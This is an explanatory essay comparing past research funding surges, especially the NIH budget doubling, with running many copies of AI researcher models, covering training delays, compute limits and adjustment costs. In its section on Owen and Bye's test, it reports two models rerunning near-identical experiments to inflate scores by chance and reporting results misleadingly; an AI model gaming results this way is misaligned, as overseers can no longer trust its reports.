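# What research funding surges suggest about adding many AI researcher copies

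## What does it mean to compare AI copies with a surge of human researchers?

A research surge is a large increase, within a few years, in the money or people devoted to a field. Governments and firms have tried such surges many times, and research output has often grown less than spending because new researchers take years to train, wages rise, and equipment and supervisors run short. Artificial intelligence (AI) may allow a different kind of surge, in which a company adds researchers by running more copies of a program on more computer chips. How well past surges predict the results of adding AI copies depends on which of these limits also apply to the copies.

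The question is practical in late 2026 because the companies that build the most capable AI systems already use them in their own research. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (November 2026) that its AI agents (programs that carry out a task over many steps on their own) completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March, while people remained central to the work. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where researchers, forecasters and policy experts could not agree whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or level off as the automation of research advanced.

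### One model, many copies

A trained AI model of this sort is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training produces the file once, over weeks or months. To use the model, a company loads the weights onto chips, which then generate text, computer code and commands to other programs. They generate this output in tokens, each a short word or part of one. The company can load the same weights onto more chips as often as it likes, and each running instance works on its own task with its own record of what it has read and done. An AI researcher copy is one such instance doing research. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 the heaviest users of Codex, a coding agent, inside OpenAI were regularly getting more than 60 hours of agent work out of a single day, which is possible only because several copies ran at the same time.

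AI copies have both advantages and disadvantages compared with human recruits. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that a new copy doesn't need years of education, because it can start with the same weights and background material as the others and share their code and experiment logs. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. In Trammell's example, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers will eventually learn to make copies more varied than human teams are.

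To estimate how many AI copies one company could run, researchers usually divide the tokens its chips can generate in a day by the tokens needed for one person's day of work. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* (October 2025), the research institute Epoch AI put OpenAI's capacity at about 19 trillion tokens a day. The number of tokens per workday is much less certain. If human thought runs at 380 words a minute, a person gets through some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, and OpenAI's chips could match 80 million workers. But GPT-5, the company's model at the time, typically needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that take a person one hour, which lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI settled on 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*,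 Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) based the number of tokens per workday on a set of AI research tasks and arrived at 2 million to 200 million. By comparison, all the leading AI laboratories together employ roughly 10,000 people.

These figures convert hardware into hours of labour, and they hold only for tasks that the model can do. Chan and colleagues' estimate also depends on the copies working at expert level and costing no more to run than present systems. Epoch AI counted the chips that already answer ChatGPT's users, and a company could not move all of them to research and still have a product to sell.

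A copy is different from a researcher-equivalent, which is the amount of AI work that replaces one human researcher on a stated set of tasks. The tasks must be stated because the number of copies needed may depend on them. Toner and colleagues divide AI research into the tasks of research engineers, such as writing the code for an experiment and keeping it from crashing, and those of research scientists, such as forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing power. Replacing one researcher may take far more copies on the scientists' tasks than on the engineers'. Running time doesn't measure how many researchers the copies replace. In an earlier report, OpenAI (2026) counted 3.1 agent-workdays in its research organisation for every human workday by mid-August, but an agent-workday is eight hours of a copy running, regardless of what the copy produces.

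In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested two models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a whole research project. They asked each to invent a technique for improving a model after its main training, then compared the results with a technique from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gains after adjusting for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical tests so that chance would raise their scores, and both reported the outcome misleadingly. Newer models still fell short of the human method, even though they had probably seen the paper in training. A single problem is weak evidence for how many copies equal one researcher in general, and Owen and Bye stress that models from a year earlier would have done far worse. But on this problem a copy was worth much less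 than a researcher, and even less after subtracting the hours a person must spend checking its claims.

### More workers, faster workers, better workers

Chan and colleagues write of AI systems that could come to outnumber, outpace and outperform people. "More AI researchers" can mean any of the three. A laboratory has more workers when it runs 2,000 copies instead of 1,000, and faster workers when each copy finishes in a day what used to take a week. It has better workers when the copies choose more informative experiments or have ideas that no number of the earlier copies would have had.

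The difference between having more researchers and having faster ones matters because some research steps have to wait for others. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. Adding engineers would not shorten that sequence. Faster engineers would shorten it, at least where thinking takes up the time, though they would still have to wait a month for a test that needs a month. On quality, Chan and colleagues concede that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius.

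Token counts don't show any of this. A million copies at human pace and 100,000 copies at ten times human pace generate the same number of tokens in a day, so the method above counts them as equal workforces. But the faster group can complete ten dependent steps of reasoning in the time the larger group takes to complete one.

Surges of human researchers provide direct evidence only about the effect of increasing their number. When a government doubles a research budget, the field gains researchers or its existing researchers get more money, but they don't think any faster. Their average ability may shift somewhat, but no hiring campaign has produced a workforce abler than all earlier scientists. If doubling the number of researchers in a field produced 50 per cent more results, that would be evidence about doubling the copies of one AI model, but almost none about replacing the model with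 a better one. Formal models often conflate number and ability. In one version of their model, Chan and colleagues treat gains in capability as proportional gains in the number of researchers, an assumption they describe as potentially questionable.

### Research as production

Economists treat research as a kind of production: labour, equipment and existing knowledge go in, and new knowledge comes out. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, begin from a version that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In its simple form it reads:

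rate of progress = constant × (researchers)^λ × (knowledge)^φ

The rate of progress is the amount of new knowledge produced in a given time, and "researchers" means the number working at once. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues measure knowledge by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability, so a discovery that halves the computing power needed doubles the efficiency. The constant accounts for the units and whatever the formula leaves out.

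Both exponents are elasticities, meaning that each gives the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another, with everything else held fixed. The exponent λ (lambda) gives the returns to headcount. If λ is one, doubling the researchers doubles progress. If λ is one half, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. Trammell explains that a value below one is plausible because research differs from manufacturing. A factory with twice the inputs can always double its output by repeating what it already does, but a second research team that repeats the first team's discovery adds almost nothing.

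The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. It is positive if earlier discoveries help with later ones and negative if the easy discoveries have already been made. If φ is below one, a constant number of researchers produces a falling percentage rate of growth. Cunningham and colleagues report this pattern in traditional industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth has required ever more research effort. Human surges are better evidence on λ than on φ because a surge of a few years changes the number of researchers a lot but the stock of knowledge only a little.

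AI copies add a feedback loop to the formula that a surge of human researchers lacks, since a discovery in biology does not create more biologists. Suppose that better algorithms let a laboratory run proportionally more copies on the same chips, and that copies do all the research. The number of researchers then rises in proportion to knowledge, so the two exponents add together, and the growth rate of knowledge increases if λ + φ is greater than one. Progress that keeps speeding up like this, without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or computing power, is a self-sustaining acceleration.

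Trammell objects that the formula allows any rate of progress, given enough researchers. He proposes a parallelisation ceiling, the most research effort a field can usefully employ at once with its existing tools for dividing and combining work. Better tools raise the ceiling, but developing them also takes research.

The constant includes equipment, which is a safe simplification only while equipment grows in step with the number of researchers. In a bakery with one oven, a second baker helps, and perhaps a third, but a tenth adds hardly any bread until somebody buys another oven. Bakers and ovens are complements. A gas oven and an electric oven are substitutes, because either can do the other's job. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another. It is the percentage by which buyers change the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one per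 cent. Inputs with an elasticity below one are complements, and adding more of just one can raise output only up to a limit. Inputs with an elasticity above one are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other.

Research tasks can be complements as well. In Benjamin Jones's model in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of the bottlenecks. Suppose AI instantly does the tasks that used to take four-fifths of a project's time, while people must still do the rest at their old pace. The project then goes five times as fast, and adding more copies doesn't speed it up further.

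### Three uses of computing power

The main equipment of AI research is computing power, or compute. Training compute goes into the final training run of a model meant for release. Experimental compute goes into testing research ideas, often through trial runs of models that won't be released. Inference compute runs existing models, including AI researcher copies. In Owen and Bye's test, each model used inference compute to plan and write code, and had a separate allowance of 3,000 hours of chip time for testing its ideas.

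In an automated laboratory, inference compute plays roughly the role that salaries play in a human one, and experimental compute plays the role of instruments. Buying more inference compute adds copies but no compute for their experiments. It may leave less for experiments, since many of the same chips can serve either purpose. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90 per cent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs took 10 per cent. They found no data on how much inference compute laboratories use for research.

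### Between money and progress

The formula includes researchers but not money, and a surge usually starts with money. Cunningham and colleagues split growth in research spending into growth in the prices of inputs and growth in their quantity. If a budget rises by 10 per cent and the prices of people and equipment rise by 6 per cent, research effort rises by only about 4 per cent.

Surges of human researchers offer evidence on five limits. The first is training time, because universities need years to produce new researchers. The second is input prices, which rise when an input has a low supply elasticity (the percentage by which the quantity supplied grows when its price rises one per cent). When extra money raises existing researchers' pay without buying more research, the effect is called wage capture. Price capture is the same effect for any input, such as chips or rented computing power.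 The third limit is quality dilution, a fall in average quality because the expansion admits weaker researchers or projects. The fourth is crowding, which occurs when newcomers must share instruments, experimental compute or promising problems that have not grown in number with them. The fifth is a shortage of supervision, because somebody has to choose the work and judge the results. In academic science, that is usually a principal investigator, the senior scientist who holds the grant and directs the laboratory.

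Rapid growth can make any of these problems worse. Economists use the term "adjustment costs" for losses caused by the pace of an expansion, such as disruption, hurried hiring and idle equipment. A field that grew to the same size over twenty years would avoid many of them.

Chan and colleagues' list of frictions for automated AI research only partly overlaps with the list for human researchers. It includes diminishing returns (including duplicated effort), shortages of compute and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and processes that take a long time, such as training runs of three months or more. It does not include years of schooling or rising salaries.

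## What happened when the NIH budget doubled in five years?

Between 1998 and 2003, Congress roughly doubled the budget of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that funds much of the medical research in American universities. This is one of the best-measured research surges. The Senate had endorsed the plan in 1997 by 98 votes to none (Gomez Diaz, Ghaffarzadegan and Larson, 2012, *Unintended Effects of Changes in NIH Appropriations*). Supporters had wanted to double the budget over ten years, but the Clinton administration chose five. Freeman and Van Reenen (2009) give the fullest economic account of the doubling in *What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* They studied it because Congress was then considering a similar increase for physics and engineering.

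The budget rose from about $14 billion a year to $27 billion. Adjusted for consumer prices, it rose 76 per cent, compared with 40 per cent over the previous decade. But the prices of what biomedical laboratories buy, including staff time, had risen faster than consumer prices. Adjusted with a price index for biomedical research, the increase was 66 per cent, so the doubled budget could pay for at most two-thirds more research.

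After the doubling, the budget rose by 3 per cent in 2004 and 2.2 per cent in 2005, fell by 0.1 per cent in 2006 and stayed flat in 2007. By 2007, inflation had cut its value by 6.6 per cent since 2004, measured by the consumer price index, and by about 11 per cent from its peak, measured by the biomedical price index. The NIH's director said that even in the worst-case scenario, people hadn't expected the budget to fall behind inflation.

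### Where the money went

The NIH spends most of its research money on grants. The most important kind, the R01, pays for one senior scientist's project and the junior researchers who work on it. A biologist who wins a first R01 can run a laboratory instead of working in someone else's. Freeman and Van Reenen give the following figures for R01s and equivalent grants.

| | 1998 | 2003 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
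| **First-time applicants** | | | |
| Applications | 6,817 | 8,377 | 9,399 |
| Awards | 1,545 | 1,720 | 1,384 |
| Success rate | 22.7% | 20.5% | 14.7% |
| **Previously funded applicants** | | | |
| Applications | 13,666 | 16,325 | 19,822 |
| Awards | 4,782 | 5,730 | 4,677 |
| Success rate | 35.0% | 35.1% | 23.6% |

For the two groups together, applications grew by 21 per cent during the doubling and awards grew by 18 per cent, so the chance of success hardly changed. By 2006, applications had risen by another 18 per cent and awards had fallen by 19 per cent. The NIH was then making fewer of these awards than in 1998, when its budget was half the size.

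Much of the new money went into larger grants. Between 1998 and 2003, the number of research grants of all kinds that the NIH paid for in a year rose by 37 per cent, from 33,703 to 46,081, and the average payment rose by 38 per cent, from about $291,000 to $401,000. Gomez Diaz and colleagues report that the agency enlarged its grants partly to avoid creating more of them than it could sustain. A larger grant may buy more research, by paying for another assistant or a better microscope, but it may also pay the same people more for the same work. The grant figures don't show how much of the increase went to each.

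The number of researchers grew much less than the budget. According to Freeman and Van Reenen, full-time senior faculty in the life sciences increased by 13 per cent while the budget doubled. Postdocs, who have doctorates and hold temporary jobs in a senior scientist's laboratory, increased by 18 per cent in the biological sciences. Laboratories found postdocs quickly because they could recruit abroad. Much of the increase came from foreign-born researchers, about half of whom had earned their doctorates outside the United States. These headcounts include people whom the NIH didn't fund, so they understate the growth in NIH-funded staff.

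### Why applications kept rising after the money stopped

Success rates fell after 2003 for several reasons. People the boom had drawn into biology were reaching the stage at which they needed their own grants. Universities had built laboratories with their own money, expecting grants won by the researchers who moved in to repay it. An R01 typically runs for about four years, so the awards made in 2002 and 2003 committed part of the budgets for 2004 to 2006. Gomez Diaz and colleagues point out that this left less for new awards just as the number of applicants peaked.

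Scarcity also led individual researchers to apply more often. Freeman and Van Reenen explain this with a small model in which a researcher wants one grant and can submit one or two proposals. Let p be the chance that a proposal succeeds, V the value of a grant and c the cost of writing a proposal. A second proposal raises the chance of at least one success from p to 1 − (1 − p)², a gain of p(1 − p), so it is worth writing if p(1 − p)V exceeds c. A star scientist with a 90 per cent chance gains only nine percentage points from a second proposal. If a budget squeeze lowers that chance to 50 per cent, the gain rises to 25 points, and the second proposal may become worthwhile. A weak applicant with a 10 per cent chance gains only nine points and may not bother.

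Successful applicants for new grants had submitted an average of 1.7 proposals per award in 2003 and 2.1 in 2007. Writing these proposals took time away from research, and other scientists had to review them. Gomez Diaz and colleagues cite an infectious disease researcher at Johns Hopkins University who told a Senate panel that the share of his time spent applying for grants had risen from about 30 per cent to about 60 per cent.

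### Did the doubling produce more science?

Freeman and Van Reenen write that most biomedical scientists thought the doubling had increased research output, but that this was hard to confirm in the data. They cite a count by the biologist Frederick Sachs in which the number of biomedical papers from American laboratories grew at the same rate after 1999 as before. Biology and medicine's share of American scientific papers didn't increase between 1995 and 2005, although their share of the country's basic research budget had grown.

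Individual grants provide another kind of evidence. Scientists who win grants tend to be better and would publish more anyway, so comparing all winners with all unsuccessful applicants would be misleading. A fairer comparison is possible because NIH officials fund applications in order of reviewers' scores, from the best down, until the money runs out. Applicants who narrowly win funding differ very little from those who narrowly miss it, apart from the money. If the funded applicants go on to publish more, the grant is the likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

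In *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2011) applied this reasoning to all R01 applications from 1980 to 2000. They estimated that a grant worth roughly $1.7 million led to one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of 7 per cent. This implies that the researcher would have published about 14 papers in that time without the grant. Freeman and Van Reenen, working from an earlier version of the study, add that the effect was larger for younger scientists.

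Studies in other countries have found similarly small effects. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015) found that grants from New Zealand's Marsden Fund were associated with 3 to 5 per cent more publications a year. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that winners of early-career medical awards in Britain published no more than unsuccessful applicants, though they later attracted more research income.

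The paper counts and grant comparisons don't show that the NIH's extra $13 billion a year achieved almost nothing, because they don't show what would have happened without the doubling. The number of American papers might have grown more slowly, in which case a steady trend could hide a gain. Other countries were expanding their research quickly, and the American share of the world's scientific articles was already falling, from 39 per cent in 1988 to 29 per cent in 2005. Paper counts also don't measure whether the papers got better.

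Jacob and Lefgren's comparison has a different weakness for this purpose. Researchers just below the funding line could still get money by reapplying or by turning to a charity or another agency, so the comparison measures the difference between an NIH grant and the next-best arrangement. Jacob and Lefgren consider their small estimate consistent with a competitive market for research funding. If the whole budget had stayed at its 1998 level, thousands more researchers would have turned to the same charities at the same time, and the charities could not have supported them all. The doubling could therefore be worth much more than the sum of the measured effects of single grants. It could also be worth less, if winners published more partly by hiring postdocs whom the losers would have hired. Most of the applications in the sample also date from before the doubling.

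### The case for high returns

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues reached a much more favourable result in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019). They traced funding to research areas instead of individual researchers, and looked for its effects in the patents of drug and biotechnology companies.

Azoulay and colleagues' design depends on an oddity in how the NIH ranks applications. A panel of specialists in one branch of science, such as cell signalling, scores each application and ranks it against the others the panel has seen. An institute responsible for one group of diseases, such as cancer, then funds the applications assigned to it in order of these ranks. An application ranked high in a weak batch can therefore get funded ahead of an equally good or better one ranked lower in a strong batch, so two research areas with equally good applications near the funding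 line may receive different amounts of money. The team took the 25 applications on either side of each institute's line and assumed that half of each area's applications in this group would be funded by chance. If cell signalling in cancer had four applications there and three received grants, the area got one more grant than expected, and the money from that grant was a windfall. After controlling for the applications' scores and ranks, the team used these windfalls to estimate how extra funding changed later patenting.

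An additional $10 million in NIH funding produced 2.7 more company patents, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of these patents concerned diseases other than the one the NIH funding was meant to address. The estimate includes company patents that draw on similar science even if they don't cite NIH work, so any patents lost because public money led companies to abandon their own projects would have lowered it.

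Other research supports the view that NIH money matters for medicine, though less conclusively. Sampat's *Taking Stock* describes a study by Margaret Blume-Kohout that compared funding and drug trials across 67 disease categories. More funding preceded more early-stage trials, but had no robust effect on late-stage ones. Sampat and three colleagues later looked at grants that the NIH could not have made with a budget 40 per cent smaller, and found that about half of the drugs approved between 2000 and 2023 had a patent citing research from at least one of them. This suggests that useful work was common among the projects that a smaller NIH would have turned down, although a citation doesn't prove that the drug needed the research.

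These results are compatible with Jacob and Lefgren's. A grant may change what a scientist discovers more than how many papers the scientist writes. Five years is also a short time to wait for a medical invention. Only a fifth of the grants awarded between 1980 and 1985 had produced work that a patent cited within ten years. When a rejected applicant gets money from a charity instead, the applicant's output barely falls, but the charity has less to give to somebody else. Comparing two applicants misses that loss, but comparing research areas can detect it if the person who goes without works in the same area.

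An extra $10 million can bring a good return even if output grows more slowly than spending. If doubling the funds raised the number of useful discoveries by a quarter, the additional money would be only a quarter as productive as the original money, but it might still be well worth spending.

This result is hard to scale up. At 2.7 patents for each $10 million, an additional $13 billion would yield about 3,500 patents, half the average yearly number of company patents in the sample. But Azoulay and colleagues measured the effect of small windfalls while the rest of the system stayed as it was. To isolate that effect, they removed changes common to a whole disease or branch of science in a given year. This keeps a burst of interest in cancer, for example, from distorting the comparison, but it also removes most of what a general surge does to everyone at once, such as raising salaries or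 making experienced staff scarce. Labs in one area that receives an unexpected grant can hire technicians at the going wage, but if every area receives more money in the same year, labs in all of them compete for technicians.

### The cost of growing quickly

Freeman and Van Reenen argue that the NIH would have got more from the same money if it had grown more slowly. Their argument begins with the difference between the number of researchers in a field and the number who enter it each year. Let K be the number of researchers, I the number of entrants and δ the share who leave each year. Then

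K this year = I + (1 − δ) × K last year.

Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers and 5 per cent leave every year. It needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. To reach 2,000 researchers in five years, it must recruit 250 people in the first year and 290 in the fifth. In the sixth year it needs only 100 to replace those who leave, so openings fall by about two-thirds even though nobody has cut the budget. If the field takes twenty years to double instead, recruitment rises gradually from 100 to about 148 a year and then drops back to 100. A real budget cut makes the fall worse, as it did after 2003, and much of the harm falls on young people who trained during the boom.

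Rapid growth is also disruptive while it lasts, and the disruption probably increases more than proportionally with the size of the expansion. Freeman and Van Reenen suggest that building five laboratories at once is more than five times as disruptive as building one. Sampat (2024), in *Doubling Down*, mentions another source of waste. Congress sets the NIH's budget one year at a time, so officials were under pressure to distribute the money quickly.

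Economists call such costs convex and often assume that they grow with the square of each year's expansion. A jump of 10 units in one year then costs 10², or 100. Growing by 1 unit a year for ten years reaches the same size but costs 1² each year, or 10 in total. In general, spreading an expansion over n equal yearly steps divides this cost by n.

That is a strong argument for patience, with two main exceptions. The first is when each expansion has a large fixed cost regardless of its size, such as a new building that will serve ten researchers as well as one. A single jump avoids paying that cost repeatedly. Freeman and Van Reenen accept this but doubt that it describes a whole national research system. In "Be Careful What You Wish For", a shorter 2008 essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they also say that a sharp increase is sometimes preferable.

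The second exception is that slow growth delays research. In the example above, the jump provides 10 additional units of research capacity in each of ten years, or 100 unit-years. The gradual path provides 1 in the first year, 2 in the second and so on, for a total of 55. It reduces disruption by 90 but provides 45 fewer unit-years of research. Which path is better depends on how much a year of research is worth, which may be a great deal in a pandemic or a race between companies. Freeman and Van Reenen leave out any benefit of earlier discoveries beyond ordinary discounting, such as making later research more productive. They reply that diminishing returns must eventually limit such benefits.

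Gomez Diaz and colleagues tried to estimate how much the NIH lost by growing so fast, using a computer simulation of grants, applications and careers fitted to four decades of American data. When they removed the doubling, total hours of research stayed about the same, even though the budget was smaller for most of the period. There were fewer researchers, but each spent less time on applications. The simulated budget overtook the real one shortly after 2009, because they assumed that a rapid increase uses up political support for later ones. In another run, they kept the doubling but had the NIH save part of the money for leaner years. Success rates were steadier afterwards, and each dollar produced more research.

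This simulation is the closest available picture of American biomedicine without the doubling, but it deserves limited trust. It reproduces the broad changes in applications and success rates but gets some of their timing wrong. Nobody can measure political support in the way the model requires. The model also measures research in hours, though an hour in a well-equipped laboratory may produce more than an hour in a poorly equipped one.

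### From a doubling to much larger increases

The NIH's records are most reliable on how a budget reaches laboratories. They show that a funder can nearly double its spending while the workforce grows by less than a fifth, and that applicants and commitments keep arriving after the budget stops growing. They are much less informative about the effect of adding people, because the surge added so few.

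The NIH results are an even weaker guide to a hundredfold increase. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the 66 per cent rise in real funding had raised scientific output by 29 per cent. That would fit a rule in which output grows with the square root of funding, so that a hundred times the funding gives ten times the output. It would fit equally well with a curve that levels off at about 1.7 times the original output, however much funding is added. The two rules match over the range that the NIH covered but differ by a factor of nearly six at a hundredfold increase. Measuring the effect of the doubling more exactly would not show which one is right.

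The same applies to adjustment costs. Studies of companies suggest that these costs are larger for research than for other investment, but the square in the formula is an assumption. The doubling was a single expansion at one pace, so nobody can work out from it how much more a faster one would have cost. The rapid rise also ended in an abrupt stop, and Freeman and Van Reenen's evidence of harm comes mostly from after the stop. If funding had kept growing slowly after 2003, the field might have absorbed the same surge with much less damage.

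Using AI researcher copies would avoid part of this damage, because a company that runs short of money can shut down copies without ending anyone's career. The arithmetic of entrants and leavers still applies to anything that takes time to build and lasts for years, including data centres and the teams that run them. If a laboratory doubles its stock of chips in a year and then holds it constant, its orders from suppliers will fall, as job openings for young biologists did.

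## Would the years needed to train researchers still slow an expansion?

Universities could not double the number of biologists in the five years Congress took to double the NIH's budget, because researchers take years to train and each year's graduates add only a little to the much larger number already at work. Freeman and Van Reenen model each year's workforce as that year's entrants plus everyone from the year before who hasn't left.

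In the earlier example, a field of 1,000 researchers loses 5 per cent of them a year and needs 50 entrants a year to stay the same size. If the government pays for 100 entrants every year, the field gains 50 researchers in the first year and slightly fewer in each later year, because a larger workforce loses more people. After t years it has 1,000 × (2 − 0.95^t) researchers, which is 1,226 after five years and 1,401 after ten. It takes about 13.5 years to grow by half.

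Those 13.5 years begin only when the first additional entrants finish their training. The median time to a doctorate in the American life sciences was eight years in 1997 (Romer 2001, *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists and Engineers?*). At that pace, the field would take more than 21 years from the additional students' enrollment to grow by half. To grow by half within five years of the first graduations, it would need more than three times the usual number of entrants.

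### How readily do people enter?

Economists disagree about how strongly entry responds to demand. Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, found that American students' decisions to study engineering were "remarkably sensitive" to career prospects. In their model, as described in the National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, students try to forecast what engineers will earn after a four-year degree, and fewer enrol if they expect the profession to be crowded by then. Students react quickly, so the delay comes from the length of the degree. According to the same publication, the model may fit people with doctorates less well, because they have to forecast demand much further ahead.

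Romer thinks universities are the obstacle. A university with many historians and few physicists can't easily turn historians into physicists, so it has reason to keep science courses hard and other courses attractive. At 21 selective universities, 54 per cent of students in second-level mathematics courses got an A or a B, compared with 85 per cent in English. Among white students, 9 per cent entered university planning to major in engineering, but only 5 per cent of graduates had majored in it. American universities awarded about as many bachelor's degrees in engineering in 1995 as in 1981, despite the spread of personal computers over that period.

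Students may also leave science because they dislike it, and Romer accepts that poor prospects for people with doctorates may have put some off. But master's degrees in engineering grew by about 70 per cent over the same period. Romer suggests that departments welcomed these students because the departments often kept part of their tuition fees.

Universities can greatly expand a single speciality. According to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets*, high oil prices and a wave of retirements raised the starting salaries of petroleum engineers in the early 2000s, and American universities produced four times as many petroleum engineers in 2013 as in 2003, almost all of them American students. That growth took a decade, even though a single speciality can attract students from neighbouring fields, which is harder for science as a whole. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar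 and Shimmotsu, 2006) estimated that after a permanent rise in research spending, the market for Canadian scientists and engineers takes two to eight years to get most of the way to its new level, plus four years for the degree.

Immigration is the main way to add researchers without waiting to train them. According to the National Academy of Engineering's *Understanding the Educational and Career Pathways of Engineers* (2018), it can change the number of engineers in the United States within a year if visas permit. Romer's figures show how much American science relied on it. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of natural science and engineering doctorates earned each year by American citizens rose from about 8,000 to 10,000, while the number earned by foreigners doubled from 4,500 to 9,000. Recruiting trained scientists from abroad quickly gives a country more of them but doesn't increase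 the number in the world.

Scientists with doctorates still have to wait to run their own laboratories. Freeman and Van Reenen report that the average age at which scientists won their first R01 grant rose from 35.2 in 1970 to 42.9 in 2005. It has barely changed since. The NIH's *Age at First R01-Equivalent Award Remains Stable Since FY21* (2026) gives an average of 43.1 for 2025, with a median of 42. These ages overstate how long it takes to learn the job. Freeman and Van Reenen attribute most of the increase to a system that favours older applicants and keeps younger scientists working in the older scientists' laboratories. But a funder that wants more independent laboratories has to wait out the delay this system causes as well as the training.

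### How quickly can a laboratory add copies?

The number of AI researcher copies doesn't depend on a yearly intake. It is

copies = inference compute available for research ÷ inference compute used by each copy.

A laboratory that runs research copies on 2 per cent of its inference chips can double the number of copies by using 4 per cent. If the additional chips already run the same model for customers, the laboratory mainly has to send them different work, which it can do within hours.

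The company can reassign only the chips it has. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing power to run models and the rest for training and experiments. Even if OpenAI had stopped all training and experiments, it could have run only about 2.3 times as much inference. The number of research copies could have grown by more than that only if OpenAI had also reassigned chips that served customers. Some chips are also hard to reassign at short notice. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that a model's main training run requires months of planning and hardware reserved for it.

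The compute each copy uses can also change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that laboratories use extra inference compute to run more copies. They could instead have fewer, possibly better copies by letting each one reason for longer before it answers. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more copies. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI does all the research, efficiency gains at the current pace would multiply the workforce a hundredfold "over months or years", whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seventy years to grow that much.

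Copying also reduces the training needed to spread a skill. If 1,000 people need a two-month course, they spend a total of 2,000 months learning, and the next 1,000 people have to take the course as well. A company only has to train a model once to write faster code for its chips. After it replaces the old weights with the new ones, every copy has the skill, whether there are ten copies or a million.

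### What still takes months or years?

If a model can't do a task, a million copies of it won't help unless they can find a way to improve the model. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems, which experienced researchers solve in hours or days. For such tasks, the relevant delay is the time needed to train a better model.

If each generation of models needed a three-month training run that could start only after the previous generation's run had finished, a laboratory could complete at most four generations a year, however many copies it had. Chan and colleagues mention two ways around this limit, though they found no direct evidence of how much either would help. A laboratory can keep improving one model with further training after the main run, and more efficient methods can shorten the run needed to reach a given level of ability.

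The delay also depends on the skill. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem, check the result automatically and learn from it, all on a computer. In biology, it may have to wait for cells to grow, so a laboratory could shorten the training of an AI programmer and still need much longer to train an AI biologist. In either case, the delay occurs once for each new skill, however many copies use it, whereas each new group of human recruits needs years of training.

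Hardware takes longer still. Chan and colleagues describe manufacturing and construction cycles that last years. Yet the stock of chips can grow much faster than a profession. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and the chip designer Nvidia have shown it is possible to double the number of AI chips in a year. A company that doubles its stock of 100,000 chips in a year takes delivery of another 100,000. With twice as many deliveries, it would end the year with 300,000 chips instead of 200,000, or 50 per cent more. In the earlier example, doubling the entrants raised the number of researchers by only 5 per cent in the first year, because entrants were such a small part of the workforce.

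The difficulty is doubling deliveries. Once the existing chip plants are full, somebody has to build new ones, and the chips then need data centres with enough electricity. Until these are ready, a laboratory can try to take over chips that others are using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. Taking over chips, like recruiting scientists from abroad, adds capacity in one place without increasing the world's total, and it may also push up the price of chips.

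### Learning the project

New researchers also have to learn how the project's code fits together, what the team has already tried and why it gave up on some approaches. Some of this is tacit knowledge, which people use without having written it down. For example, an experienced engineer may know that one warning in an experiment's log is harmless and that another means the results are worthless.

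Human researchers gain such knowledge by working. Freeman and Van Reenen treat it as a second product of a research project, alongside the published findings, because the person who did the work usually knows best how to use the results. But running an AI model doesn't normally change its weights, so what a copy learns during a project stays in its own record of the work. Later copies start without that knowledge unless the company saves the record as notes for them or uses it to train the next model.

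Epoch AI observes that AI systems could accumulate knowledge much faster than people if millions of copies learned from their work and shared the results, but it doesn't estimate how much copies already learn this way. In July 2026, Trammell wrote that continual learning (a model's ability to go on learning while in use) still needed investment. Copies will probably acquire know-how sooner in AI research than in most sciences. Chan and colleagues note that AI research is mostly digital and that AI companies have unmatched data on how their own staff do it. There is much less data on skills such as a biologist's ability to tell when a cell culture looks wrong.

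### Does adding copies delay a late project?

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of an operating system at IBM, wrote in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. He admitted that this was an oversimplification, but reasoned that experienced staff must stop work to teach the newcomers, the manager must divide the tasks again, and a larger team spends more time communicating.

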